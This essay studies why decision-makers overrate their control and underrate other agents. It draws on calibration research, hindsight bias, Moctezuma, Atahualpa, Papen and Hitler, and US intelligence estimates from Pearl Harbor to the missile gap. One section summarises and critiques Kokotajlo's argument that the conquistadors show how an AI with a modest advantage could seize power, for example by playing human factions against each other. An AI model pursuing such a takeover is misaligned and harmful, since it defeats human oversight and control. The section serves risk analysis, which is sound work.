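# Why people overestimate their control of powerful technologies and underestimate other agents

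## The two errors and how they are measured

People who run armies, power stations, spacecraft or computer systems have to judge how much they can control events and what the other agents involved can do. They can overestimate their own control or underestimate the other agents. Historians have described both errors in wars, engineers have described them in accidents, and psychologists have measured milder versions in the laboratory.

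US leaders overestimated their control when they invaded Iraq in 2003. Friedman (2025) recounts in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that they invaded on the intuitive assumption that their forces could easily stabilise the country once Saddam Hussein had fallen. They first estimated the cost at $50 billion, which Friedman and Zeckhauser judge in *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion* to have been too low by a factor of nearly a hundred.

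In 1814 British commanders in India underrated the Gurkhas of Nepal. The commanders were used to enemies on the plains who fled a determined attack, and they had trouble even finding the some 12,000 Gurkhas they marched against in the mountains. According to a history quoted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003), British officers learned caution only after several defeats, although Britain eventually won.

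Control is the ability to make a system or an agent do what one intends, and to stop or correct it when it does not. An agent is anything that pursues goals, such as a person, an army, a state or perhaps a machine. People overestimate their control when they believe they have more of this ability than they do, and they underestimate an agent when they believe it can do less than it can. The opposite errors also occur. People sometimes have more control than they think, and governments sometimes overestimate what a rival can do or means to do, which scholars of international politics call threat inflation.

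Either error can occur without the other. In 2002 American intelligence analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, but Friedman notes that the tubes were for conventional rockets. American officials thus overrated Iraq's weapons programme at about the same time as they overrated their own ability to run the country. A chess player, by contrast, may know her own strength exactly and still take a strong newcomer for a beginner. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, expect people to underrate both themselves and their rivals on easy tasks.

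The two errors tend to merge when the thing people hope to control is itself an agent. A ruler who thinks a new ally is a fool will, for the same reason, think that ally is easy to dismiss.

### Three forms of overconfidence

The word "overconfidence" covers several different mistakes, and Moore and Healy separate three of them by what one has to check the belief against.

Overestimation means thinking that one's own performance, or chance of success, is better than it is. Collins's blog post *Overconfident about overconfidence* gives the example of professional golfers, who typically believe they sink about 75% of their six-foot putts, when the average is closer to 55%. Moore and Healy include a person's "level of control" among the things that can be overestimated, so overrating one's control is a kind of overestimation.

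Overplacement means thinking that one is better, relative to others, than one is. Collins cites the finding that 93% of American drivers rate themselves better than average. (Strictly, most drivers could be better than the average if a few were dreadful. They could not all be better than the median driver, the one in the middle of the ranking.)

Overprecision means being more certain of one's beliefs than their accuracy justifies. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, the range contains it only about half the time.

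This scheme has no separate category for underrating another agent. That error often shows up as overplacement, because someone who judges herself accurately but underrates her rival will rank herself too high. A person can also overestimate herself without overplacing herself. If two people each score six on a ten-question quiz and one of them guesses eight for both, she has overrated herself and her rival by the same amount.

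Writers often use evidence for one form of overconfidence as evidence for another, so the forms need to be kept apart. Collins complains that drivers' belief that they are above average is no evidence of whether overconfidence led a company into a disastrous merger. Some forms are also more consistent than others: in the studies that Moore and Healy review, overprecision is the most persistent, while overestimation turns into underestimation when the task is easy, and people tend to underestimate their control when they have a lot of it. Researchers still dispute whether some people are overconfident in general. In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) concede that the correlations between separate measures tend to be modest, but they find a stable core common to the measures.

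People overrate their own skill even when they have good information about it. APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* reports a survey by Heck and colleagues of about 3,000 tournament chess players, who receive frequent, exact and public ratings of their skill. The players still overrated themselves by 89 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, and the weakest players overrated themselves the most.

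### Calibration and the Brier score

Researchers can compare a chess player's belief about their skill with their rating, but they have no such true value for a forecast of a single event. A general who gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses may have judged badly or had bad luck. Researchers therefore usually collect many forecasts and measure their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Generals who give themselves a 70% chance are well calibrated at that level if they win about 70 of every 100 such battles, and overconfident if they win 50.

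The most common way to turn such a record into one number comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. For a yes-or-no question, write p for the stated probability and o for the outcome, with o equal to 1 if the thing was true and 0 if it was not. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is as bad as possible, and lower is better. (Brier's own version added up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave figures twice as large.)

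Suppose someone rates each of 100 statements 90% likely to be true, and 60 of them are true. The penalty is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, for each true statement and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, for each false one. Two other people rate the same statements, one giving 60% every time and the other 50%.

| Stated each time | Cost of 60 true statements | Cost of 40 false statements | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 | 32.4 | 0.33 |
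| 60% | 9.6 | 14.4 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 10.0 | 0.25 |

The confident judge does worse than one who claims to know nothing. The figures are plausible, since the nearly 2,000 national security officials whom Friedman surveyed were right about 57% of the time when they said 90%.

If a fraction f of the statements is true and the forecaster always says p, the score equals f(1 − f) + (p − f)². When f is 0.6, the first term is 0.24 whatever the forecaster says. The second term is the penalty for bad calibration, which is 0.09 for the person who says 90% and zero for the person who says 60%. As Brier pointed out, the best constant forecast is therefore the frequency with which the event occurs.

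Good judgement also requires telling true statements from false ones. Someone who always says 60% in this example is perfectly calibrated, but her answers are not much use because they are the same for true and false statements. A forecaster who gave 90% to the 60 true statements and 10% to the 40 false ones would score 0.01.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare a meteorologist in the Atacama Desert, where it almost never rains, with one on Mount Washington, where the weather changes often. The desert forecaster will almost surely have the better Brier score but may be less skilled. They suggest comparing people only with others who judged the same question with similar information.

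Friedman and Zeckhauser's own example shows how little a Brier score can prove in a single case. Before the 2011 American raid on a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit put the chance that Osama bin Laden lived there at 95%. The agency's deputy director said 60%, a team with orders to be sceptical said roughly 40%, and President Obama called it fifty-fifty. Bin Laden was there, so their Brier scores are 0.0025, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.25, in that order. If he had been living elsewhere, the scores would have been 0.90, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.25, and the sceptical team would have scored best. Friedman and Zeckhauser count the episode against Obama's foresight, but only as an indication.

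### Why a story of disaster is weak evidence

Most claims about overconfidence in public life are based on stories in which somebody in charge was sure that all was well and turned out to be wrong, rather than on a set of scored forecasts. Such stories can be true and still show little about overconfidence.

One difficulty is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think it more foreseeable than it was. Fischhoff demonstrated it with an account of the Gurkha war. Students who weren't told the ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while students told that the British had won put it at 57%. Students told, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among those who weren't told the ending. Across all the events he tested, knowing an outcome raised students' estimates of its likelihood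 by about 11 percentage points. When he asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending, knowing it still raised their estimates by about nine points.

People also misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff describes a study in which people wrote down predictions before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972 and later tried to recall those predictions. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

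It is less clear how much to discount a story for this reason. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failures. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a study of 351 scientists by Blank and colleagues (2026). Scientists who had registered their predictions in advance found their results no more or less expected afterwards than the others did, and Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is.

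Hindsight bias probably distorts some accounts a good deal and others hardly at all, and a reader cannot easily tell which. Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2022), in *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?*, report that the bias also appears in written accounts such as Wikipedia articles. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

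The choice of cases is probably a larger difficulty. A reactor meltdown leads to an inquiry and many books, but people rarely remember what operators believed if they were equally confident and ran their reactor for thirty years without trouble. If 90 of 100 commanders are confident, confidence has no effect on who wins, and 20 of the commanders lose, then on average 18 of those 20 will have been confident. A historian who studies only the defeats may conclude that confidence caused them, though it was just as common among the victors. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes tested the conclusions of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases she had chosen without regard to the outcome, and got a different answer each time.

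Often nobody wrote down what the people involved believed. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* notes that scholars who blame wars on the optimism of both sides often infer that optimism after the fighting. Their argument can then become circular, because they use the defeat as proof of the overconfidence that is supposed to explain it.

A leader whose policy fails was not necessarily overconfident. Obama sent 30,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan in 2009, and the policy failed to contain the Taliban. But Friedman and Zeckhauser show that, by most accounts, he doubted from the start whether it would work. A person can be right to take a chance that they know will probably fail. For example, a one-in-five chance of $100 is worth more on average than a three-in-five chance of $10, even though it fails more often.

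Even a written estimate that proves too hopeful does not by itself prove that the planner was biased. People choose the plan that looks best, which is more likely than the others to have been overrated by accident. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, show that planners should therefore expect disappointment on average even if their estimates are unbiased. The online entry *Optimizer’s curse* reproduces their illustration, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a planner who picks that option and trusts its estimate will be disappointed by that amount on average.

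Assessing any case requires an estimate recorded before the outcome and the results of comparable cases, including those that went well. The estimate need not be a percentage, since a budget or an evacuation plan also shows what the people who made it expected. If there is no record, overconfidence is unproved but not ruled out.

The evidence from the invasion of Iraq answers the first question fairly well, because the $50 billion estimate was made before the spending. The evidence from the Gurkha war is weak on this question because it comes from a history published in 1938, more than a century after the event, which describes the commanders' habits and defeats but not the odds any of them would have given for an easy campaign. On comparable cases, the same history says the commanders' earlier enemies on the plains ran away from a resolute attack, so an officer who expected the Gurkhas to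 run had some experience to support that belief.

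## Rulers who thought they could contain a newcomer, 1519 to 1933

The men in power before the fall of the Aztecs, the fall of the Incas and the rise of Hitler got different things wrong, and one of them may not have got much wrong. Yet popular histories often tell all three events as one story, in which a man in power lets a newcomer in, expects to manage him and loses everything.

### Moctezuma and Cortés

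Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, lived in Tenochtitlan, a capital of some 200,000 people, and drew tribute from much of central Mexico. In November he let the Spaniards into the city with many hundreds of their local allies. By August 1521 Moctezuma was dead and Cortés held the ruins of the city.

The familiar explanation is that Moctezuma took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl, whose return from the east the Aztecs expected. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, finds no meaningful evidence that anyone told such a story before the conquest. Its parts came together only in the 1560s, in a history that a Spanish friar compiled with the help of young Aztec nobles. That history also lists omens of the invasion, and Townsend suspects that the nobles went looking for omens afterwards because their own families stood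 accused of having foreseen nothing. If so, the legend is a case of hindsight with a motive. (A ruler who mistook 500 men for gods would in any case have been overestimating them.)

Moctezuma was well informed about the Spaniards' numbers and movements. He had the coast watched after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517. When Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent painters to record the numbers of men, boats and "deer", as the Aztecs called the horses, and messengers then reported on every stage of the march inland. He offered yearly tribute if the Spaniards would turn back, and he apparently tried at least twice to have them killed on the way.

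Moctezuma then let the Spaniards in, and Townsend thinks he had a good reason. He had learned that they won battles in open country. His army might have overwhelmed them by numbers, but with enormous losses and in sight of his own capital. The subject peoples put up with Aztec arrogance in return for peace, and they would probably have revolted if the Aztecs could not beat a few hundred strangers quickly.

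Cortés claimed that he seized Moctezuma within about a week of arriving and ruled the empire through him for months. Townsend doubts this. Cortés needed to report an early and willing surrender in his letters home, because the Spanish king could lawfully annex only lands that submitted freely or lost a just war. She dates the seizure to April 1520, when a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez landed with orders to arrest Cortés. If she is right, Moctezuma contained the Spaniards for about five months. The Aztecs then rose and drove them out, killing between 400 and 600.

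Moctezuma had no way of knowing about Europe. His priests searched their libraries and could not identify the strangers, although one man warned that they were scouts and that others would follow. Seven ships with men and supplies reached Cortés in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521. These reinforcements helped persuade the surrounding towns to join him.

If Townsend is right, Moctezuma was roughly correct about the Spaniards' weapons and hostility, and underestimated only how many more Spaniards could come. But the evidence for his reasoning is thin. His closest advisers died in the war and no Aztec account survives from the 1520s or 1530s, so Townsend has to infer much of Moctezuma's thinking from his actions.

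### Atahualpa at Cajamarca

Atahualpa had just defeated his brother Huascar in a civil war over the Inca empire when Francisco Pizarro marched into the town of Cajamarca in November 1532. Pizarro had 168 soldiers, while Atahualpa was camped nearby with an army that the Spaniards estimated at 30,000 or more.

Atahualpa and the Spaniards had been exchanging messages and gifts, and Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, insists that the Spanish attack was a betrayal of these talks, not a battle. The Spaniards offered to fight for Atahualpa against his enemies. He gave them maize beer, which to an Inca marked them as his subjects, and agreed to visit them the next day. He came on a litter with an unarmed escort who sang and cleared the road, and he left most of his veterans in camp. Pizarro had hidden horsemen in the buildings around the square. At his signal they massacred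 the escort, and Pizarro dragged Atahualpa off his litter and took him prisoner.

Atahualpa seems to have thought little of the Spaniards. In *Instrucion del Inga Don Diego de Castro Titu Cussi Yupangui*, an Inca account from about 1570, his nephew Titu Cusi Yupanqui says the Incas set out with knives and lassos instead of weapons of war. He says they meant to catch and butcher the horses, which they took for a new kind of llama, and paid no attention to so few men. In the Spanish version, a messenger of Pizarro's reported before the ambush that Atahualpa's people had laughed off his warnings, saying that the strangers were few and had only two guns, and that lances would soon kill the horses. In the same version, Atahualpa complained after his capture that his captains had told him to think lightly of the Spaniards.

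Agreement between an Inca and a Spanish account is weaker evidence here than it would normally be, because both sides had reason to make Atahualpa look arrogant. Titu Cusi Yupanqui held that Atahualpa had usurped the throne from Titu Cusi's father, and the Spaniards liked to tell the story as the defeat of a proud unbeliever.

Even if Atahualpa thought this, he was not obviously wrong about an open fight on that day. Covey cites a witness who remembered Spaniards wetting themselves with fear as they waited. Later events suggest that the Incas did underrate the horses and steel, since a few Spaniards held Cuzco against a large Inca army in 1536. But Atahualpa lost his freedom because he misread Pizarro's intentions. It apparently did not occur to him that men who had brought presents and offered an alliance would attack him during a visit.

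Atahualpa misjudged the Spaniards again after they took him prisoner. He promised to fill a large room with gold and two more with silver in return for his freedom, and he did. By Titu Cusi Yupanqui's account, he gave the treasure partly out of fear and partly to win Spanish help against his rivals. He also had Huascar killed, and then believed he had nobody left to fear. Pizarro executed him in 1533 on a charge of plotting, for which Covey finds little evidence, and put another Inca prince in his place. Atahualpa's hope of release was reasonable even by European custom, since Spain had freed King Francis I of France after capturing him in 1525.

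### Was the conquerors' advantage small?

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, used these wars to dispute some colleagues' belief that an AI could seize power only if it was stronger than the rest of the world combined. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that small groups had already conquered huge regions without anything like that strength.

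Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, is a third example alongside the conquerors Cortés and Pizarro. In the years up to 1513, he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannon than he did, and he had no help from plague or civil war.

Kokotajlo observes that all three men began with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, knew little about the places they were invading, and fought their own countrymen along the way. Their technology was better, but he doubts that it was enough. He does not think 500 local warriors could have taken Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then left. He guesses that the Europeans also needed their skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained by practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés,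 and the Portuguese had been taking African ports for a century. An AI with a similar advantage over its opponents might therefore take over without a miraculous weapon, perhaps by advising one group of humans against another.

Readers objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such takeovers might need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three histories. Before reading them, he had recorded what he expected to conclude in the post *predictions questions about conquistadors*, for instance that disease had mattered in Peru mainly by thinning the native armies and setting off the civil war. This was good practice, but because he was predicting his own conclusions, he was also the judge of whether he had been right. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reported that his overall opinion had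 not changed.

The dates partly support him. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, months after Moctezuma had let Cortés in, and it killed the Spaniards' allies as well as their enemies. In Peru, an epidemic arrived before Pizarro did and probably killed the previous emperor, whose sons then fought over the throne. Disease helps explain why Peru was divided, but it cannot explain why either ruler let the Spaniards come so close.

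Local allies are a bigger problem for the idea that a small force won. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors made the final assault on Tenochtitlan. At most about one attacker in eighty was Spanish, and the war was largely fought between Mexicans. Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would eventually have starved or lost without these allies. Kokotajlo can reply that this is how a takeover works, because the Spaniards ended up in control of the coalition and later broke their treaties with its members. The city-state of Tlaxcala, their most important ally, had its own reasons for joining. It fought Cortés at first, and made peace after he had burned more than ten villages.

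Townsend's account also poses the opposite problem for the argument, because she thinks the technological gap was huge. Metal armour stopped most arrows, while crossbows and guns pierced the Aztecs' cotton armour. Several weeks into the last campaign, Cortés wrote of losing his first man. She thinks Cortés or some later expedition was bound to win. If so, Mexico and Peru show what a large advantage can do, and Kokotajlo's claim about small ones rests mostly on Albuquerque. Albuquerque had real successes, but in 1513 he failed to take Aden, the port that guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, so he never fully closed the ocean to his rivals.

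Much of the evidence that the conquerors were cunning comes from their own accounts. Kokotajlo repeats Cortés's claim that he ruled Tenochtitlan through a captive emperor, but Townsend rejects that claim for most of the period. Covey describes how later writers recast the hostage-taking at Cajamarca as a decisive battle. The historian Matthew Restall, whose *When Montezuma Met Cortés* is the subject of an essay in The New York Review of Books, treats European accounts of the conquest as "mythistories", part record and part political invention.

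Several conquistador expeditions failed, although Kokotajlo also denies that he chose only the winners, on the ground that the conquistadors did not have many failures. Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four reached Mexico eight years later. Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, led some 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States from 1539. He took chiefs hostage much as Pizarro had done, but he died in 1542, about half his men also died, and the expedition made no lasting conquests. In 1570 a Spanish mission settled in Virginia with a local convert, Paquiquineo, as its translator. After the ships left, he led a rising that killed all but one of the Europeans, and Philip II called off further exploration of that coast, according to The New York Review of Books.

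De Soto's failure matters most because he had horses, steel and exactly the experience that Kokotajlo thinks made the difference, but he did not find an empire with one ruler to capture. These failures don't refute Kokotajlo's main claim, which is only that such takeovers are "occasionally possible", since one genuine case would prove that. But they weaken his explanation and make it hard to say how often a small force with such advantages succeeds.

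### Papen and Hitler

Hitler's aims were well known in Berlin by January 1933. His party had won 37% of the vote in July 1932 and become the largest in the Reichstag, the German parliament. Days later, according to The History Place, he demanded the chancellorship, other cabinet posts including the Interior Ministry, a new propaganda ministry, and an enabling act that would let him rule by decree. President Paul von Hindenburg refused to make him chancellor then, but Hitler had everything he had demanded by the end of March 1933.

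The conservatives around Hindenburg hoped to gain the support of Hitler's voters without giving him control of the state. Franz von Papen, chancellor in 1932, publicly argued that the Nazis had to share responsibility for governing, and that the constitution should then be reformed. He repeated this argument in his defence at the Nuremberg trials, in testimony held by Harvard Law School. His successor, General Kurt von Schleicher, tried to split the Nazi party instead. When that failed, he asked Hindenburg for emergency powers against the party, according to a document in the online archive German History in Documents and Images.

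Papen, meanwhile, was bargaining without Schleicher's knowledge. On 4 January 1933 he met Hitler at the house of a banker, Kurt von Schröder. After the war, von Schröder recalled in *Banker Kurt Baron von Schröder’s Report on a Meeting* that Papen proposed a government of conservatives and Nazis, led jointly, if possible, by himself and Hitler. According to the lecture *The Nazi "Seizure" of Power*, Papen also tried to calm Hitler's anger over the refusal of the previous August by blaming it on Schleicher.

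On 30 January Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor and Papen vice-chancellor. The conservatives expected several arrangements to hold Hitler in place:

- Nazis held three of the eleven cabinet posts. Besides Hitler they were Wilhelm Frick at the Interior Ministry and Hermann Göring, who had no national ministry but became acting interior minister of Prussia, by far the largest German state.
- Papen was also the national government's commissioner for Prussia, which made him Göring's superior there.
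- Hindenburg could dismiss the chancellor, and a government without a majority in parliament needed his signature for emergency decrees. He agreed to receive Hitler only when Papen was present.

Papen was sure that this would work. He boasted that within two months they would have pushed Hitler "so far into the corner that he'll squeak" (quoted in German History in Documents and Images). He is also supposed to have told another doubter that "we've hired him". Other people reported both remarks, so the exact words are uncertain. The division of cabinet seats is better evidence of what he expected, because he negotiated it before the outcome was known.

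Göring's post gave him control of the Prussian police. In February he enrolled about 50,000 auxiliary police, most of them from the Nazis' own paramilitary forces, and Papen, who outranked him, did not stop him.

On 27 February an arsonist burned the Reichstag building. The next day Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended freedom of speech, press and assembly, and allowed the police to hold people without trial. It also let the national government take over the powers of any state government that failed to keep order. The police arrested thousands of Communists, and by mid-March the Nazis had used the decree to take control of the states they did not already run.

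The Enabling Act of 23 March made Hitler less dependent on parliament and the president. Because it changed the constitution, it needed a two-thirds majority, but Hitler's coalition had won only about 52% of the vote on 5 March. The Communist deputies were in custody or in hiding, stormtroopers stood in the chamber, and the Catholic Centre Party accepted Hitler's promises. The act passed by 444 votes to 94. The cabinet could now make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution, and the chancellor issued them instead of the president. Hitler no longer needed Hindenburg's emergency decrees, so Papen's access to the president lost most of its value. Hindenburg had in any case soon begun to meet Hitler without Papen.

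The conservatives still had their majority in the cabinet, but Hitler did not put matters to a vote. Papen gave up his Prussian office in April, and Göring became premier of Prussia. Under its terms, the Enabling Act would lapse if another government replaced the present one. Alfred Hugenberg, the leader of the conservatives' main party, resigned from the cabinet in June, but Hitler went on using the act as if nothing had changed.

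The conservatives had trusted institutions that could restrain Hitler only if somebody was willing to use them against him. Conservative ministers accepted both the Reichstag Fire Decree and the Enabling Act, partly because they too wanted to crush the Communists and be rid of parliament. Papen underestimated Hitler, but he also helped to remove limits that he disliked for his own reasons, and he expected the ones that protected him to remain.

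A similar plan had already failed in Italy, where Mussolini took office in 1922 with a minority of Fascists in his cabinet and was a dictator by 1925. But one worked in Finland, where Pehr Evind Svinhufvud became president in 1931 with the backing of the far-right Lapua movement. When the movement began an armed revolt in 1932, Svinhufvud turned the army and the law on it within days. The revolt failed, and he banned the movement under a law it had demanded for use against Communists. Papen's gamble was not certain to fail, but Hindenburg never turned the army or the law on Hitler's government.

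In June 1934 Papen attacked the Nazis in a speech at Marburg. Two weeks later Hitler had Schleicher killed, along with Edgar Jung, who had written the speech. Time's *It Shouldn't Happen to a Papen* credits Hindenburg with saving Papen. Hindenburg died on 2 August, and Hitler took over the powers of the presidency, including the power to dismiss the chancellor.

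## Estimates of rival states, 1941 to 2023

Historians have to infer Moctezuma's expectations from his actions. They have better evidence for the twentieth century, because governments by then employed officials to write reports on what rival states could do. Governments have since released many of these reports, which are dated and often include numbers, so readers can compare them with what the rivals turned out to have.

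### Japanese aircraft before Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from Japanese carriers attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. American pilots soon faced the Zero, a naval fighter that few people in Western aviation knew about.

*Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke, 2017) compares American intelligence reports on Japanese aviation between 1920 and 1941 with what Japan actually had. In the 1920s American officers toured Japanese air stations and factories, and reported correctly that Japan depended on foreign designs. During the 1930s Japan shut foreigners out, and by 1937 its engineers could design first-rate aircraft without foreign help. The Americans, now relying largely on press releases and chance sightings, kept reporting that Japan could only copy. One report that July described a "dearth of local inventive ability".

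American officers explained away evidence that Japan could design capable aircraft. The G3M, a new bomber, was a Japanese design, but one officer took it for a copy of a German Junkers and another for a Heinkel with Junkers parts. A captured Japanese bomber pilot said that the Zero fighter was supposed to dive on an enemy and climb away, not engage in aerobatics. He was describing the Japanese navy's tactics, which resembled American ones, but the Americans concluded that the Zero could not manoeuvre well.

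Contempt for the Japanese was common in the West. Sir Robert Brooke-Popham, the British commander in the Far East, looked at Japanese troops across the frontier from Hong Kong and doubted that they could make an "intelligent fighting force". An American book of 1939 called the Japanese "daring but incompetent aviators". Pyke, however, finds nothing so crude in the secret reports. The people who wrote them had been right in the 1920s and seem to have kept the same view after it stopped being true.

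The same officers were right about Japanese industry. They reported that it lacked machine tools, skilled workers, fuel and reserve aircraft, and concluded that Japan could not win a long air war against the United States. Japan designed excellent planes during the war but could not build enough of them. Pyke thinks the officers' judgement of Japanese industry mattered more than their mistakes about technology, which contributed to the early American defeats but did not cause them.

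Early in 1941 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, sent a now-famous warning that the Peruvian minister had heard of a Japanese plan for a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. The report was a second-hand rumour at the time, though it looks prophetic now. According to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, Washington had no good means of checking it and did not act on it.

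### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States dropped one on Hiroshima. Nearly every American forecaster had expected the Soviets to take longer.

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project and probably knew more than anyone about what building an atomic bomb required. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* lists three different forecasts that Groves made in 1945. In September he told the War Department that the Soviets would need 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need 5 to 20 years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, "more likely the latter". The Soviets did work in secret, and they tested a bomb less than four years later.

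Physicists who knew less about the project's industrial side came closer. Leo Szilard suggested six years in October 1945, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz suggested five in 1946. Irving Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, thought three years possible, according to Time's *World War III Preview*. But the physicist Arthur Compton said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970.

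Groves had a poor opinion of Soviet engineers. President Truman reportedly thought the Soviets would never build a bomb and, according to War on the Rocks, an American website on military affairs, wondered afterwards how "those Asiatics" had managed it. But Groves also had a serious argument. The Soviet economy was in ruins, and an organisation he ran had secretly bought up 97% of the world's known uranium. Gordin agrees that the uranium shortage and the state of Soviet industry slowed the Soviets most. Groves did not allow for Stalin's ability to force a starving country to pay for the bomb anyway, or for the Soviet spies in his own project. The physicists' estimates were closer partly because they had paid less attention to these real obstacles.

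The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became more definite and less accurate over time. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable.

They had good evidence that this was wrong. In early 1947 an informant reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. The only large-scale use for calcium that pure was extracting uranium metal, and 30 tons a month was enough for perhaps 60 tons of uranium. The analysts saw that this implied two large reactors, but decided that the Soviets could not be running them because pre-war geological surveys showed too little uranium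 ore in the country. In fact the Soviets were mining poorer ores, some of them in the Urals.

The analysts then based their timetable for the Soviet project on the American one. They assumed that by mid-1947 the Soviets had got as far as the Americans had by December 1942, and calculated that January 1950 was the "absolute lower limit" for the date of the first Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one four months before that.

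The CIA did not change its forecast immediately after the Soviet test. On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents, describes how Air Force scientists traced it to a Soviet explosion. On 20 September a group of senior scientists wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff supporting the finding. That same day, CIA analysts issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. (Steury dates the last such forecast to 24 August, five days before the test, but Burr cites the September paper by its number and title.) Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

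The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". He could say so only by counting from the earliest possible date instead of the most probable one.

Within weeks American officers were overestimating the Soviets instead. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of usable bombs even at the end of 1951.

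### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviets tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. In October they launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Politicians compared such figures with American plans and warned of a "missile gap".

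The agencies later lowered their forecasts, but not by nearly enough. In February 1960, in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, they expected the Soviets to have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. That August, in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they disagreed widely about the number for 1963. New intelligence then led them to cut the figures sharply in September 1961, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. By October 1963, when they wrote *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, they knew that the Soviets had put their first type of ICBM on only four launchers. The State Department's Office of the Historian has since published the February 1960 estimate and later ones.

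| Date | Whose figure | ICBM launchers in 1961 | ICBM launchers in 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | Director of Central Intelligence | – | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | – | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | – | 200 |
| September 1961 | Most agencies | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
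| October 1963 | Later count | 4 | 105–120 |

(The later count leaves out launchers at the Soviet test range, of which about 15 were probably usable in 1963.)

The February 1960 forecast for 1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. All the agencies had thought more than 200 launchers unlikely, but none had considered a number as low as four. Once they had better information, most correctly forecast the 1963 figure two years ahead.

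In 1968 Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, reviewed what had gone wrong with the missile gap estimates. His paper is part of the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The intelligence agencies could follow Soviet missile tests but could not search most of the Soviet Union for launch sites, so they decided that finding no sites did not prove there were none. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but American defence planners needed some.

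The agencies therefore guessed at what the Soviets would want. They calculated how many missiles it would take to destroy American bomber bases, and concluded that the Soviets' best chance to gain an advantage would be in 1961, before the United States had protected its own missiles. This is mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival will reason as one would in its place. In fact, the Soviets seem to have decided in about 1958 to build very few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better type.

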